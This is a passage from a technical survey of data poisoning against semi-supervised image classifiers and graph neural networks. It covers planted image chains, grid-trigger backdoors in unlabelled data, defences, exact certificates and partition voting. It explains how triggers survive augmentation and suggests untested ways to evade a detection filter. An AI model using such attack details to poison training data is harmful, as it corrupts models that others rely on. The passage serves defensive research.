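The second list starts one epoch later, so the formula tests whether $u_j$ repeats the changes in $u_i$ after a one-epoch delay. Despite the name, a low value means a strong influence.

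Suppose the probability of "cat" for one planted image is 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9 over five epochs, and for the next image in the chain it is 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The first three changes for the first image are 0, 0.5 and 0.3. The last three changes for the second image are the same, so the value for this class is zero. An unrelated image might go from 0.1 to 0.9 between the first and second epochs and stay there. Its last three changes are all zero, so its value when compared with the first image is $0.5^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.34$.

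The defender averages each image's five lowest values and removes images with very low averages. Using anywhere from two to ten neighbours instead of five gave similar results.

On CIFAR-10, with FixMatch, 40 labels and 0.2% planted images, the normal images had an average score of about 0.02. The planted images averaged 0.00003, and all of them scored below 0.0002. The filter separated the two groups perfectly in all of Carlini's tests, which included MixMatch and SVHN. When the attack had failed to change the target's label, the filter still caught every planted image, but it also flagged 0.1% of the normal ones, or about 50 images on CIFAR-10. Losing them did not measurably reduce accuracy. The normal images closest to being flagged were near-duplicates of one another, which explains why they scored low and why the model does not need them.

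The main drawback is training time, because the defender has to train once to get the scores and again after removing the suspected examples. A single FixMatch run took 20 hours of GPU time on CIFAR-10 and more than five days on STL-10.

Carlini expected later attacks to beat this filter too. A limited search found none that had, but also no sign that anyone had seriously tried, and his own attacks all predate the filter.

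Averaging over five neighbours may be a weakness, because in a chain of only five planted images, each has just four planted neighbours and a normal image must supply the fifth value. If that value is 0.02 and the others are 0.00003, the average is about 0.004, which is twenty times the highest score of any planted image in the CIFAR-10 test. A defender could respond by averaging over two neighbours. Five images are probably also too few to connect two unrelated photographs, but they might be enough when the defender starts from a model that the attacker already has. The attacker can then search for a source very close to the target, and such attacks succeeded in eight of ten attempts with 0.1% planted.

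An attacker could also make the filter remove normal images by planting several near-copies of each one. With Carlini's limit of 1% planted images, or 500 on CIFAR-10, the attacker could target 100 images with five copies each. Losing 100 random images out of 50,000 would hardly matter, but the attacker could choose images that help the model classify the target correctly. No published work has tested either of these attacks.

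### Backdoors in the unlabelled data

A chain of poisoned images changes the label of one image, while a backdoor affects any image that carries the trigger. In Dey and Islam's tests, the attacker installed a backdoor by flipping labels, but an attacker can also install one using only unlabelled images.

Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022), in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, first tried older backdoor attacks and found that nearly all failed. Some used images from the wrong classes, and the model gave these a mixture of pseudo-labels, so it never connected the trigger with one class. Others used a small trigger, which FixMatch often removed when it blanked out part of the image. Others used a delicate pattern, which random changes to the image destroyed.

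Their own attack avoids all three problems. The attacker takes real images of the chosen class and adds a faint grid of bright dots across the whole picture. The model labels these images correctly at first because they really belong to that class. As it trains on them repeatedly, it comes to rely on the grid, which is a simpler clue to the class than the picture itself. It then assigns the chosen class to any image with the grid.

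In most tests, Shejwalkar and colleagues planted images amounting to 0.2% of the training data, or 100 images on CIFAR-10. Against FixMatch, the attack worked on 88.1% of CIFAR-10 test images containing the trigger, 97.1% on SVHN, 92.4% on STL-10 and 91.8% on CIFAR-100. It was least effective against FlexMatch on STL-10, at 49.8%. The attacker does not need access to the labelled data or knowledge of the network's design.

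Shejwalkar and colleagues also tried to install a backdoor with chains of images like Carlini's, running from normal images to copies with a strong trigger. This had little success because the trigger in many of the images was too weak for the model to learn from.

Connor and Emanuele studied how the pseudo-labels given to planted images affect a backdoor attack. They planted 500 images (1%) in CIFAR-10, using a trigger with a mark in each corner. With no other changes to the images, the attack succeeded 73.7% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between classes. Moderate distortion raised the average to 93.6%, because the pictures were harder to recognise and the model was therefore more likely to rely on the trigger. With strong distortion, the attack failed completely, because the planted images received pseudo-labels from many different classes and the trigger no longer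 predicted any of them.

In tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues, the grid attack generally worked best when planted images made up 0.2% to 0.4% of the data. It became weaker above that because some of the planted images got other labels.

### Existing backdoor defences did little

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested five existing defences against their attack. Three of them try to repair a model after training:

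- Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on the labelled images.
- Fine-pruning first removes the neurons that normal images do not activate.
- Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes one copy of the model, then trains the original to imitate that copy's internal activity.

Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) works during training instead. It assumes that the model learns planted images unusually quickly, so it picks out the images whose loss falls fastest and trains the model to do badly on them. The table gives the percentage of triggered test images that the model assigned to the attacker's class.

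| Data and learner | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | NAD | ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FixMatch | 88.1 | 81.5 | 82.6 | 64.0 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ReMixMatch | 84.3 | 76.8 | 81.8 | 61.3 | 86.1 |
| SVHN, FixMatch | 97.1 | 95.2 | 98.1 | 92.1 | 97.1 |
| SVHN, MixMatch | 83.7 | 79.4 | 80.8 | 80.4 | 84.1 |

NAD was the most effective, but the attack still worked more than 60% of the time, and accuracy on normal images dropped, from 94.5% to 82.3% on SVHN with FixMatch. Fine-pruning had to remove so many neurons that the model could not recover, and the trigger still worked on most images even with 80% of them gone. ABL failed because FixMatch's strong random augmentation keeps the loss on poisoned images about as high as on normal ones.

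The fifth defence, Strip, examines images while the model is in use. It strongly perturbs each image and checks whether the prediction changes. An unchanged prediction suggests that the model is responding to a trigger. Strip detected more than 90% of the images with triggers on SVHN with FixMatch but failed in the other three cases. It seems to need a backdoor that works almost every time, so slightly less reliable backdoors are harder to detect.

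Connor and Emanuele did not test any defences. They expected defences that work on a finished model, including fine-pruning, to do about as well after semi-supervised training as after supervised training, but the fine-pruning results in the table are not encouraging. They also point out that two standard filters for training data, activation clustering and spectral signatures, look for unusual groups of images within each class, which requires labels that unlabelled images don't have. A defender could group the images by pseudo-label instead, but pseudo-labels are the model's own guesses and change during training.

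Changes in pseudo-labels during training may help detect poisoned images. In the attacks that Connor and Emanuele followed, the backdoor stayed weak for a long time and then formed suddenly. At that point, nearly all the planted images switched to the attacker's class, including some that the model had confidently placed in another class. Connor and Emanuele suggest removing images whose pseudo-labels change this quickly.

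Carlini's third filter is the closest existing defence, but Shejwalkar and colleagues did not include it, and it might miss a backdoor. Many of the planted images get the right pseudo-label from their own content and do not depend on other planted images. Those that switch labels may do so in the same epoch, whereas the filter detects images that follow one another with a delay. His first two filters have even less signal to detect, since the planted images are different photographs that are neither collinear nor close together in pixel space.

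### Blurring, complementary labels and mix-up

*Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer defence, Backdoor Invalidator, which leaves the planted images in the training set. It combines three changes to training that are meant to stop the model from learning the trigger.

The first defence is to blur every image slightly. The successful triggers are fine, repetitive patterns, and blurring weakens these much more than it weakens the outline of a dog or a ship.

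The second is to train on complementary labels, which state what an image is not. The model learns that a planted image is not a cat or a truck, for example, rather than that it is a bird. Wang and colleagues argue that a model can easily learn to link a trigger to one class, but that using the trigger to rule out all the others is much harder. For each class $j$, the method creates a complementary label with probability $(1 - g_j)\,\sigma$, where $g_j$ is the model's probability for that class and $\sigma$ is the share of images that get the same prediction after slight and heavy changes. Early in training $\sigma$ is small, so the model learns little from its guesses until they become more consistent.

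The third change comes in the second stage of training, when ordinary pseudo-labels return. The method uses mix-up, which blends unlabelled images with labelled ones and blends their labels in the same proportions. The labelled image always gets at least half of the weight, so a trigger from a planted bird image may appear in an image labelled mostly "horse". This deliberately spreads the trigger over many classes, as happened by accident in the attacks that Connor and Emanuele made too strong.

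Wang and colleagues report that their method reduced the average success rate of the leading attacks from 84.7% to 1.8%. These figures are close to the averages for only two of the five attacks they tested, Shejwalkar and colleagues' grid and a less visible pattern called Freq. The other three attacks seldom worked even without a defence. The next table shows how much each change contributed against the grid, with FixMatch as the learner.

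| Changes to training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 93.8 | 71.1 | 91.8 |
| Blur | 92.6 | 8.9 | 59.4 | 11.2 |
| Complementary labels | 86.4 | 1.2 | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| Mix-up | 93.9 | 26.7 | 70.4 | 53.8 |
| Blur and mix-up | 93.1 | 5.7 | 65.9 | 12.4 |
| All three | 93.4 | 2.5 | 65.4 | 3.2 |

Complementary labels give the most protection but greatly reduce accuracy. Mix-up restores most of the lost accuracy. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by almost six percentage points. Wang and colleagues acknowledge such losses later in the paper, although they state in the abstract that the method does not sacrifice accuracy on clean data.

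The defence lowers accuracy more when labels are scarce. The CIFAR-10 results above are for 4,000 labels. With 250 labels the defended model reached 86.4% accuracy, and with 40 it reached 78.1%. The attack still succeeded only 1.9% of the time with 250 labels and 3.2% with 40. Shejwalkar and colleagues report about 90% accuracy for an undefended FixMatch with 40 labels, roughly 12 percentage points more than the defended model. Defenders with few labels therefore lose the most accuracy, although they have the most to gain from semi-supervised learning.

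The defence also weakened when the attacker planted more images. On CIFAR-100, the grid's success rate rose from 3.2% to 21.3% when the planted share grew from 0.2% to 1% of the data, enough to put the trigger on every training image of the chosen class. On CIFAR-10, the rate reached only 7.6% with the trigger on half of the class.

The comparison with older defences provides less evidence than it seems to. Wang and colleagues reused some earlier results, and their SVHN figures for the four older defences against the grid attack match those of Shejwalkar and colleagues. Their STL-10 figures for these defences are identical under the grid and Freq attacks, which is almost certainly a copying error. The large drop in attack success does not depend on either comparison.

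All five attacks predate the defence, so none is adaptive. An attacker who knew about the blur would look for a smoother trigger, such as broad bands of light and dark across the whole image. This trigger would still have to survive FixMatch's random augmentations, and the model would still train with complementary labels and mix-up. The ablation tests complementary labels alone and mix-up alone, but not the two together without the blur, so it does not show how well the method would work against a trigger that the blur leaves intact.

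Wang and colleagues also prove a guarantee about accuracy, though it is not a certificate. Under certain assumptions, complementary labels lead to the same ideal classifier as ordinary labels, and the trained model approaches that classifier as the amount of data grows and the pseudo-labels become more accurate.

Like the two backdoor studies from 2022, this work assumes the given labels are correct. Mix-up depends directly on that assumption because each blended image takes at least half of its label from a labelled image. An attacker who could also flip some given labels would spread those errors through the blends. Wang and colleagues suggest combining their method with defences for labelled data in such cases, but when they tried this with ABL and fine-pruning, neither worked well because there were too few labels.

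## Exact certificates for small graph neural networks

None of the defences described so far can rule out a stronger attack than the ones in their tests. A certificate can, but it may not establish how many label flips an attack needs. Suppose an attack changes a prediction with five flips, and a certificate shows that no attack can change it with two or fewer. The smallest number that works could then be three, four or five. An exact certificate determines, for any budget, whether some set of flips within that budget changes the prediction.

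Exactness matters most when comparing models. A loose certificate may understate one model's robustness more than another's, so the model with the lower certified accuracy may be the more robust one.

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) took an earlier approach, based on probabilities. In theory, the method flips every training label with probability $q$, trains a classifier on each noisy version of the labels, and takes the majority prediction. If the majority is large, a few flips by an attacker cannot overturn it. When 99% of the classifiers agree, the paper's simplest formula certifies four flips at $q = 0.3$ but none at $q = 0.1$. More noise therefore strengthens the guarantee for a given majority, but it also makes the classifiers disagree more. In practice, the method avoids training all these classifiers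 by using linear least-squares models, whose predictions are linear in the labels, and bounding the vote with a formula. The certificate therefore holds with certainty, whereas earlier smoothing methods relied on random sampling and their certificates held only with high probability. On 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, the smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% against 23 flips, enough to change over 99% of an undefended network's predictions. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 50% against 175 flips among 50,000 labels. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier. It is also loose, since a tighter calculation for the same majority certifies about twice as many flips.

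*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* presents the first exact poisoning certificate for neural networks. It applies to networks with infinitely wide layers, where a manageable formula describes the effect of training.

### From a wide network to a linear programme

The formula uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which for two nodes $i$ and $j$ is

$$Q_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\langle \nabla_\theta f_i,\, \nabla_\theta f_j \rangle\big].$$

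Here $f_i$ is the network's output at node $i$, and its gradient measures how much that output changes with each weight in $\theta$. The average is over random starting weights. When $Q_{ij}$ is large, the same changes to the weights raise both outputs, so training on node $i$ also affects node $j$. These gradients change during training in an ordinary network but stay fixed in an infinitely wide one, where the kernel depends only on the network's design, the graph and the features. A label-flipping attacker can't change any of these.

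Lingam and colleagues' NTK attack uses this kernel with a squared loss, which makes the predictions linear in the labels. Sabanayagam and colleagues instead use the soft-margin loss, $\max(0, 1 - y_i f_i)$, which is zero once a labelled node's score has the right sign and a size of at least 1. A penalty on the weights of the last layer, with strength set by a constant $C$, completes the training objective. An infinitely wide network trained this way gives the same predictions as a support vector machine with the kernel $Q$. Its score at a test node $t$ is

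$$f_t = \sum_i y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{ti}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le C .$$

The numbers $\alpha_i$ are the dual variables, and training sets them as follows:

- If $y_i f_i$ is above 1, the label is easy to fit and $\alpha_i$ is 0.
- If $y_i f_i$ is below 1, the model has not fully fitted the label and $\alpha_i$ is $C$.
- If $y_i f_i$ is exactly 1, $\alpha_i$ can be anything from 0 to $C$.

In label propagation, the score is a fixed matrix times the labels, but here it also depends on the dual variables, which change with the labels. Take two similar labelled nodes with $Q_{11} = Q_{22} = 1$ and $Q_{12} = 0.8$, and let $C$ be 10. If both labels are positive, each dual variable is $1/1.8 \approx 0.56$. If the attacker flips one label, both dual variables rise to $1/0.2 = 5$, because giving similar nodes opposite labels requires larger coefficients. An attacker therefore cannot calculate the effect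 of several flips by adding up their individual effects.

To test a prediction, the certificate looks for the flips that push its score furthest towards the other class. Written directly, this is the two-level problem from the start, with a training run inside the search. Sabanayagam and colleagues turn it into a single problem in three steps:

1. They replace the training run with the conditions on the dual variables above. The support vector machine's training problem is convex, so any values that meet these conditions are a correct result of training.
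2. They remove the products of variables. The term $\tilde{y}_i\alpha_i$, where $\tilde{y}_i$ is the possibly flipped label, can only be $\alpha_i$ or $-\alpha_i$. A new variable $z_i$ takes its place, with linear inequalities that force it to the right value for either label. A second set of variables does the same for products of $\tilde{y}_i$ and $z_j$.
3. They express the choice between the cases for $\alpha_i$ with switches that can only be 0 or 1.

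The result is a mixed-integer linear programme, which has a linear objective and linear constraints but requires some variables to be whole numbers. No step involves an approximation. The score is defined to be positive when the original prediction is unchanged. If the lowest score is above zero, no allowed set of label flips can change the prediction. Otherwise, the solution contains a set of flips that changes it.

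With $m$ labels and two classes, the programme has $3m$ binary variables, and the worst-case solving time grows exponentially with that number. Sabanayagam and colleagues say that the only alternative, trying every set of flips, is infeasible beyond one or two flips. This seems too pessimistic for their two-class tests, which mostly use 20 labels. There are only about 60,000 ways to flip up to six of 20 labels, and training a support vector machine on 20 examples takes a tiny fraction of a second. The linear programme becomes more useful as the number of labels grows.

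### Certifying one prediction or many together

In a sample-wise certificate, each test node is considered separately, so the attacker can choose different label flips for each one. In a collective certificate, the attacker must choose one set of flips for the whole test set, and the certificate gives the number of predictions that can change at once.

Label propagation on the six-node graph shows the difference between sample-wise and collective certificates. An attacker allowed two label flips can make the prediction for $u$ wrong by flipping $a$, or the prediction for $v$ wrong by flipping $b_1$ and $b_2$, so neither prediction can be certified sample-wise. Making both wrong takes three flips, so a collective certificate guarantees that at least one stays correct. It does not identify which one, so a guarantee for a particular node still requires a sample-wise certificate.

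Sabanayagam and colleagues compute the collective certificate by adding a binary variable for each test node, which records whether its prediction has changed, and maximising the number of changed predictions. On the two largest classes of Cora ML with 20% of the labels flipped, the sample-wise certificate could not guarantee any prediction for any network, while the collective certificate guaranteed that 38% to 46% of predictions would stay the same, depending on the network.

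The sample-wise results were even worse with more classes. On Citeseer, with six classes and 120 labels, a GCN had 66% accuracy on clean labels but a certified accuracy of 10.7% against one flip and 0% against two. SGC, a simplified GCN without non-linear steps, did better, at 35.3% and 9.3%. The attacker may need a different flip for each node, so these figures do not mean that a single flip could reduce the whole model's accuracy this far.

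The multi-class programme is much larger, so Sabanayagam and colleagues also tried a faster, inexact certificate. It lets the attacker choose separate label flips for each class's score, which no real attacker can do. On Citeseer, its results matched those of the exact certificate or fell short by less than one percentage point.

### Which networks resist flips best

The table gives the collective certified ratios for eight networks with one hidden layer. A certified ratio is the percentage of test predictions that the attacker cannot change, whether or not they are correct. CSBM is a synthetic graph with 200 nodes, in which nodes of the same class are about four times as likely to be connected as nodes of different classes. The other two graphs contain the two largest classes of a citation graph. With 20 labels, a budget of 5% is one flip and a budget of 10% is two.

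| Network | Cora ML, 5% | Cora ML, 10% | Citeseer, 5% | Citeseer, 10% | CSBM, 5% | CSBM, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 86.4 | 55.6 | 65.6 | 50.0 | 85.7 | 67.0 |
| SGC | 88.8 | 63.2 | 69.2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 88.9 |
| APPNP | 89.6 | 62.4 | 69.6 | 50.8 | 83.6 | 60.8 |
| GIN | 81.6 | 61.6 | 72.4 | 50.8 | 82.3 | 64.2 |
| GraphSAGE | 80.4 | 56.8 | 75.2 | 55.2 | 85.5 | 64.7 |
| GCN Skip-α | 85.2 | 57.2 | 75.6 | 53.2 | 85.6 | 66.1 |
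| GCN Skip-PC | 84.4 | 58.0 | 81.2 | 59.2 | 90.6 | 82.0 |
| No graph (MLP) | 66.0 | 44.0 | 65.2 | 43.2 | 76.1 | 50.7 |

No network is best on every graph. APPNP, which spreads its predictions over the graph similarly to label spreading, does best on Cora ML with one flipped label but is among the weaker networks on CSBM. GCN Skip-PC, which has skip connections that pass information from an early layer directly to later ones, does best on Citeseer.

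The ranking of the networks also depends on the type of certificate. With two flips on Cora ML, APPNP has the highest sample-wise robustness and SGC the highest collective robustness. But their collective scores are very close and vary by around ten percentage points with the random seed. The certificate is exact for a given graph, set of labels and set of test nodes, but five seeds and 50 test nodes are too few to rank networks that score so similarly.

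Sabanayagam and colleagues draw several conclusions about network design:

- **Activations.** Removing a GCN's non-linear steps, which turns it into an SGC, generally leaves it at least as robust. The gain is large on CSBM and negligible on Citeseer with two flips.
- **Depth.** Networks with two or four hidden layers were mostly no more robust than networks with one, and often less. On Cora ML, a four-layer GCN did better than a one-layer GCN at small budgets, but a two-layer GCN did worse.
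- **Skip connections.** They tended to help or make little difference, but adding more layers to networks with skip connections did not improve robustness. Designers often use these connections to make deeper networks work.
- **Use of the graph.** Giving edges more influence raised robustness up to medium budgets and lowered it at large ones. Synthetic graphs with more edges or higher homophily showed the same pattern.

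The network that ignores the graph has the lowest certified ratio in every column of the table, but with half of the labels flipped it has the highest on all three graphs. On Cora ML, its ratio is then 17.2%, compared with 8.4% for a GCN. A plausible reason is that the graph lets a correct majority outweigh a few wrong labels, but also spreads the wrong class once the majority is wrong.

### The plateau at medium budgets

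On several graphs, the collective certificate shows that as the flip budget grows, robustness falls sharply at first, stays almost constant over a range of budgets, and then falls again. The plateau is surprising because one would expect each additional flip to make more predictions vulnerable.

| Network and graph | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Polblogs | 73.2 | 42.4 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 4.4 |
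| GCN, Cora ML | 86.4 | 55.6 | 46.8 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 41.6 | 8.4 |
| GCN, Citeseer | 65.6 | 50.0 | 41.6 | 35.6 | 29.2 | 21.6 | 6.8 |
| SGC, CSBM | 93.5 | 88.9 | 82.3 | 67.0 | 50.0 | 27.6 | 1.2 |

Attacks alone could not establish this pattern. If additional flips did no more damage after the third, the search might have got stuck, as Liu and colleagues' greedy search seems to have done on MNIST. The certificate rules this out by proving that no better set of flips exists for the model.

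Sabanayagam and colleagues say the cause is unclear. The effect is strongest on Polblogs, whose nodes have no features, and making a synthetic graph denser can produce it. But the effect also appears in the network without a graph at some budgets on CSBM, so the graph cannot fully explain it.

The plateaus may arise because the certified ratio counts changed predictions in a problem with only two classes. Flipping a few labels from one class to the other may be enough to make the model predict the second class everywhere. Roughly half of the test nodes were already predicted to be in that class, so their predictions don't change. To change those as well, the attacker has to make the model reverse the two classes, which takes many more flips. This would explain why the plateaus on Polblogs and Cora ML lie a little below 50% and end by the time half of the labels are wrong. It does not explain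 why the ratio for SGC on CSBM rises past 50% without levelling off, although SGC's results vary so much between seeds at those budgets that the average could hide plateaus in individual runs.

If this explanation is right, the plateau is not very reassuring. A model that gives every node the same class is useless, but its predictions on the plateau would still count towards the certified ratio. Certified accuracy at the same budgets would help somewhat, but accuracy for each class would show the problem more directly.

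### What the certificate does not cover

The certificate is exact only for infinitely wide networks. For a real network whose narrowest layer has $w$ units, the output differs from that of an infinitely wide network by at most a constant times $\ln w/\sqrt{w}$, with a probability that approaches one as $w$ grows. The value of $\ln w/\sqrt{w}$ falls from 0.69 at the 16 units used in Bissessur and colleagues' tests to 0.08 at 16,000 units. Nobody has worked out the constant, so a defender cannot tell whether a particular network is wide enough for the certificate to hold.

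The certificate also assumes the soft-margin loss and a fixed value of $C$. Practitioners usually train GNNs with a different classification loss, and a defender who tunes $C$ on poisoned labels may choose a different value. Lingam and colleagues found that tuning can greatly change how much damage an attack does.

Computing time limits the method to small label sets. A sample-wise certificate for two classes took seconds to minutes per node. Collective certificates on the two-class Cora ML graph took 4.2 hours on average and up to three days. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit at 100 to 200 training labels. Many semi-supervised problems are within this limit, including the standard version of Cora ML with 140 labels. However, when Sabanayagam and colleagues used only 70 labels for Cora ML's seven classes,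 the exact multi-class certificate was too slow, and even the inexact one took about 20 minutes per node.

The certificate measures robustness but does not improve it, and it does not identify or repair wrong labels. A defender can still use it on labels that may already be poisoned. If flipping up to three of the received labels cannot change a prediction, and the attacker flipped at most three, then training on the original labels would have given the same prediction. That prediction may still be wrong, because the model can make mistakes even on clean labels. When a prediction cannot be certified, the defender knows to distrust it and learns which flips could have changed it, which might help in choosing labels to recheck.

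### Faster certificates for larger datasets

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, avoid most of this computation by choosing a small $C$. They prove that if

$$\max_i \sum_j |Q_{ij}| \le \frac{1}{C},$$

then every dual variable equals $C$, whatever the labels are. The reason is that no dual variable can exceed $C$, so the score at any labelled node can be at most $C$ times the sum on the left, which is at most 1. The model therefore never fits any label by more than the required margin, and every label keeps its full weight.

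In the example with two similar nodes, the sum is 1.8. Setting $C$ to 0.5 meets the condition and makes both dual variables 0.5 before and after the flip. With the dual variables fixed, the prediction is the sign of $\sum_i y_i Q_{ti}$. This sum is linear in the labels, so the best attack on one prediction, as in label propagation, is to flip the labels that support it most until the sign changes. This gives the exact number of flips in polynomial time. For a single model with more than two classes, Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that an exact certificate can also be computed in polynomial time.

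Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10, a network trained without labels first turned the images into features, and an infinitely wide network then learned from the 50,000 labels. The certificates for some test images held against up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. The method also works with a squared loss, but that requires the kernel between every pair of training images, so when they tested this version on a single model, they used only the ones and sevens in MNIST.

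The speedup reduces accuracy. Every label has the same dual variable, so training can no longer refine the boundary between classes by giving more weight to labels that are hard to fit, as a support vector machine normally does. Mohgaonkar and colleagues accept that such a small $C$ may not be best for clean data, but describe the accuracy as competitive. Gosch and colleagues say that the larger scale requires a further loss of accuracy on clean data. The certificate still applies only to infinitely wide networks.

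Mohgaonkar and colleagues' theorem holds for any kernel, including that of a GCN, but they did not test it on graphs. The earlier results suggest that such a test would be worthwhile. On Citeseer, Sabanayagam and colleagues used a $C$ of 0.0001 and could compute the exact multi-class certificate. On Cora ML, they used values of 0.003 to 0.004 and found the computation too slow, which they attribute to the larger $C$. If the kernel's entries on Citeseer are small enough, the $C$ used there may already meet the condition, and the faster method would then not reduce accuracy.

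## Voting over partitions of the labels

The exact certificates depend on a formula for how infinitely wide networks learn. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposed a defence that needs no such formula and works with ordinary networks. The defender splits the labels into groups, trains a separate model on each, and predicts by majority vote, so a flipped label can affect only one vote.

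### How many flips a vote can survive

A hash function, which turns any input into a fixed number, assigns each labelled example to one of $k$ groups. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by $k$. The label must not enter this calculation, or flipping it could move the example to another group and affect two models.

Let $n_c$ be the number of models that vote for the winning class $c$, and $n_{c'}$ the number that vote for another class $c'$. One flip changes the labels of one group, so at most one model changes its vote. The worst case is a model that switches from $c$ to $c'$, which lowers $n_c$ by one and raises $n_{c'}$ by one. The gap between them shrinks by two. After $r$ flips the gap is still at least $n_c - n_{c'} - 2r$, and $c$ wins as long as this is not negative, or not below one if ties go to $c'$. Levine and Feizi break ties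 in favour of the class with the lower number, so the prediction cannot change if

$$r \le \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor ,$$

where the last term in the brackets is 1 if $c'$ would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 80 models cast 50, 20 and 10 votes for three classes. If 15 models switch from the first class to the second, both have 35 votes. The prediction therefore tolerates 15 flips if the first class wins ties and 14 if the second does. Even a unanimous vote tolerates at most 40 flips, because the formula never gives more than $k/2$.

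The proof covers every attack within the budget, even if the attacker knows the groups and the training method. It also applies to each prediction separately, so it protects against targeted attacks. But it requires deterministic training, since otherwise a model's vote might change even when its labels stayed the same. To make training deterministic, Levine and Feizi fix the random seed for each model and sort the training examples.

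### Models that share the unlabelled data

Using more groups raises the limit of $k/2$ but leaves fewer labels for each model. SS-DPA, Levine and Feizi's variant for label flipping, reduces this problem by using semi-supervised learning to train each model on all the unlabelled examples as well as the labels in its own group. It also sorts the examples and assigns them to groups in turn, instead of using a hash, so that the groups have equal sizes.

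Running a method such as FixMatch separately for every group would be slow, because each run would go through all the unlabelled data. Levine and Feizi therefore train one network without labels to turn images into features, then train a small classifier for each group on those features. Flipped labels cannot affect the features, but planted images like Carlini's could, which would affect every classifier.

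In the next table, the last column gives the number of flips at which certified accuracy falls to 50%.

| Data | Groups | Labels per group | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Flips at 50% certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 80.8% | 95.6% | 485 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
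| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

The vote is far more accurate than the individual models when they make different mistakes. With 3,000 groups on MNIST, the average model is wrong more than 40% of the time, but the wrong votes are spread over several digits. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends heavily on the unlabelled images. Without them, 1,000 models averaged only 23.2% accuracy, and their vote reached 44.5%.

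If each group has $s$ labels, the limit of $k/2$ flips is $1/(2s)$ of all the labels. Certifying any prediction against an attacker who can flip 5% of the labels therefore requires groups of at most ten labels. Many attack tests allow 30%, which would require an average of fewer than two labels per group.

Levine and Feizi show that even one label per group can be enough on easy data. For the MNIST ones and sevens, they first sort the images into two clusters without using labels. Each of the 13,007 models then has one labelled image, and gives a test image the same label if both are in the same cluster and the opposite label otherwise. The models' vote was correct for 95.5% of test images, and each of those predictions was certified against 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of the labels. The method works because the clusters almost match the digits, so the labels are needed only to identify which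 cluster is which digit.

### Whether one flip really turns a model

The guarantee assumes that a single flip is always enough to change a model's vote. This is plausible for a model trained with ten labels but very conservative for one trained with 5,000. Suppose ten models vote unanimously for a class that also wins ties, and changing any one model's vote takes 20 flips. The formula guarantees that the prediction is safe against five flips, but the attacker has to change six votes, which takes 120 flips, so the prediction is actually safe against 119.

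Mohgaonkar and colleagues close this gap with EnsembleCert. The method first calculates how many label flips within each group would change that model's vote to each other class. It then finds the smallest total number of flips that would overturn the majority. This is a form of the knapsack problem, and the time to solve it grows only with the square of the number of groups.

With this more exact count, many small groups can be worse than a few large ones. On CIFAR-10, the median correctly classified image was certified against 219 label flips with 10 groups and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, the figures were 356 flips with 12 groups and 82 with 1,200. These results are for infinitely wide networks with a squared loss and a strong penalty on large weights. The strong penalty already makes each network resistant to flips, and when the penalty was very weak, more groups helped.

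Mohgaonkar and colleagues also found that one model trained on all the labels could have much higher certified accuracy than a vote. On the MNIST ones and sevens, a single model had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at a budget where the best vote had a certified accuracy of zero. Partitioning is therefore most useful when the defender has no better way to certify the underlying model, as is usual with ordinary networks.

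*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is more favourable to voting. It links the number of poisoned examples that any defence can tolerate to the number of examples needed to learn the task. If the conjecture is true, partition voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that its models learn from as few examples as any learner could. The differences that Mohgaonkar and colleagues found could fall within that constant factor. The condition on the models is also hard to meet when labels are scarce.

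### Too few labels to share out

Gosch and colleagues tested ordinary partitioning on graphs and found that it failed. With 40% of the nodes in Cora ML labelled, splitting the labels into 281 groups leaves an average of four per group. The graph has seven classes, so a model trained on four labels has no labelled examples of at least three classes.

Their main experiments label 30% of the nodes, or 843 nodes. Splitting these labels into 80 groups leaves about ten in each. With clean labels, the vote of 80 GCNs was only about 40% accurate, compared with 78.8% for one GCN trained on all the labels. With 100 groups, the vote's accuracy fell to just over 20%.

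Each GCN in these tests trains on only half of its group's labels and uses the other half to choose the training epoch. If the seven classes were equally common, a given class would be missing from 46% of random sets of five labels. A model trained without examples of a class has no basis for voting for it. Common classes are present in more groups, so they probably also receive many of the mistaken votes, and the mistakes don't cancel out as they do on MNIST.

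Even 843 labels is six times the usual 140 on Cora ML. With 140 labels split into groups of ten, there would be only 14 models, and no prediction could be certified against more than seven flipped labels.

The defender could spread the graph's communities evenly over the groups, since an attacker who only flips labels cannot change the communities. The defender cannot give each group an equal number of labels from every class, because the assignment must not depend on the labels.

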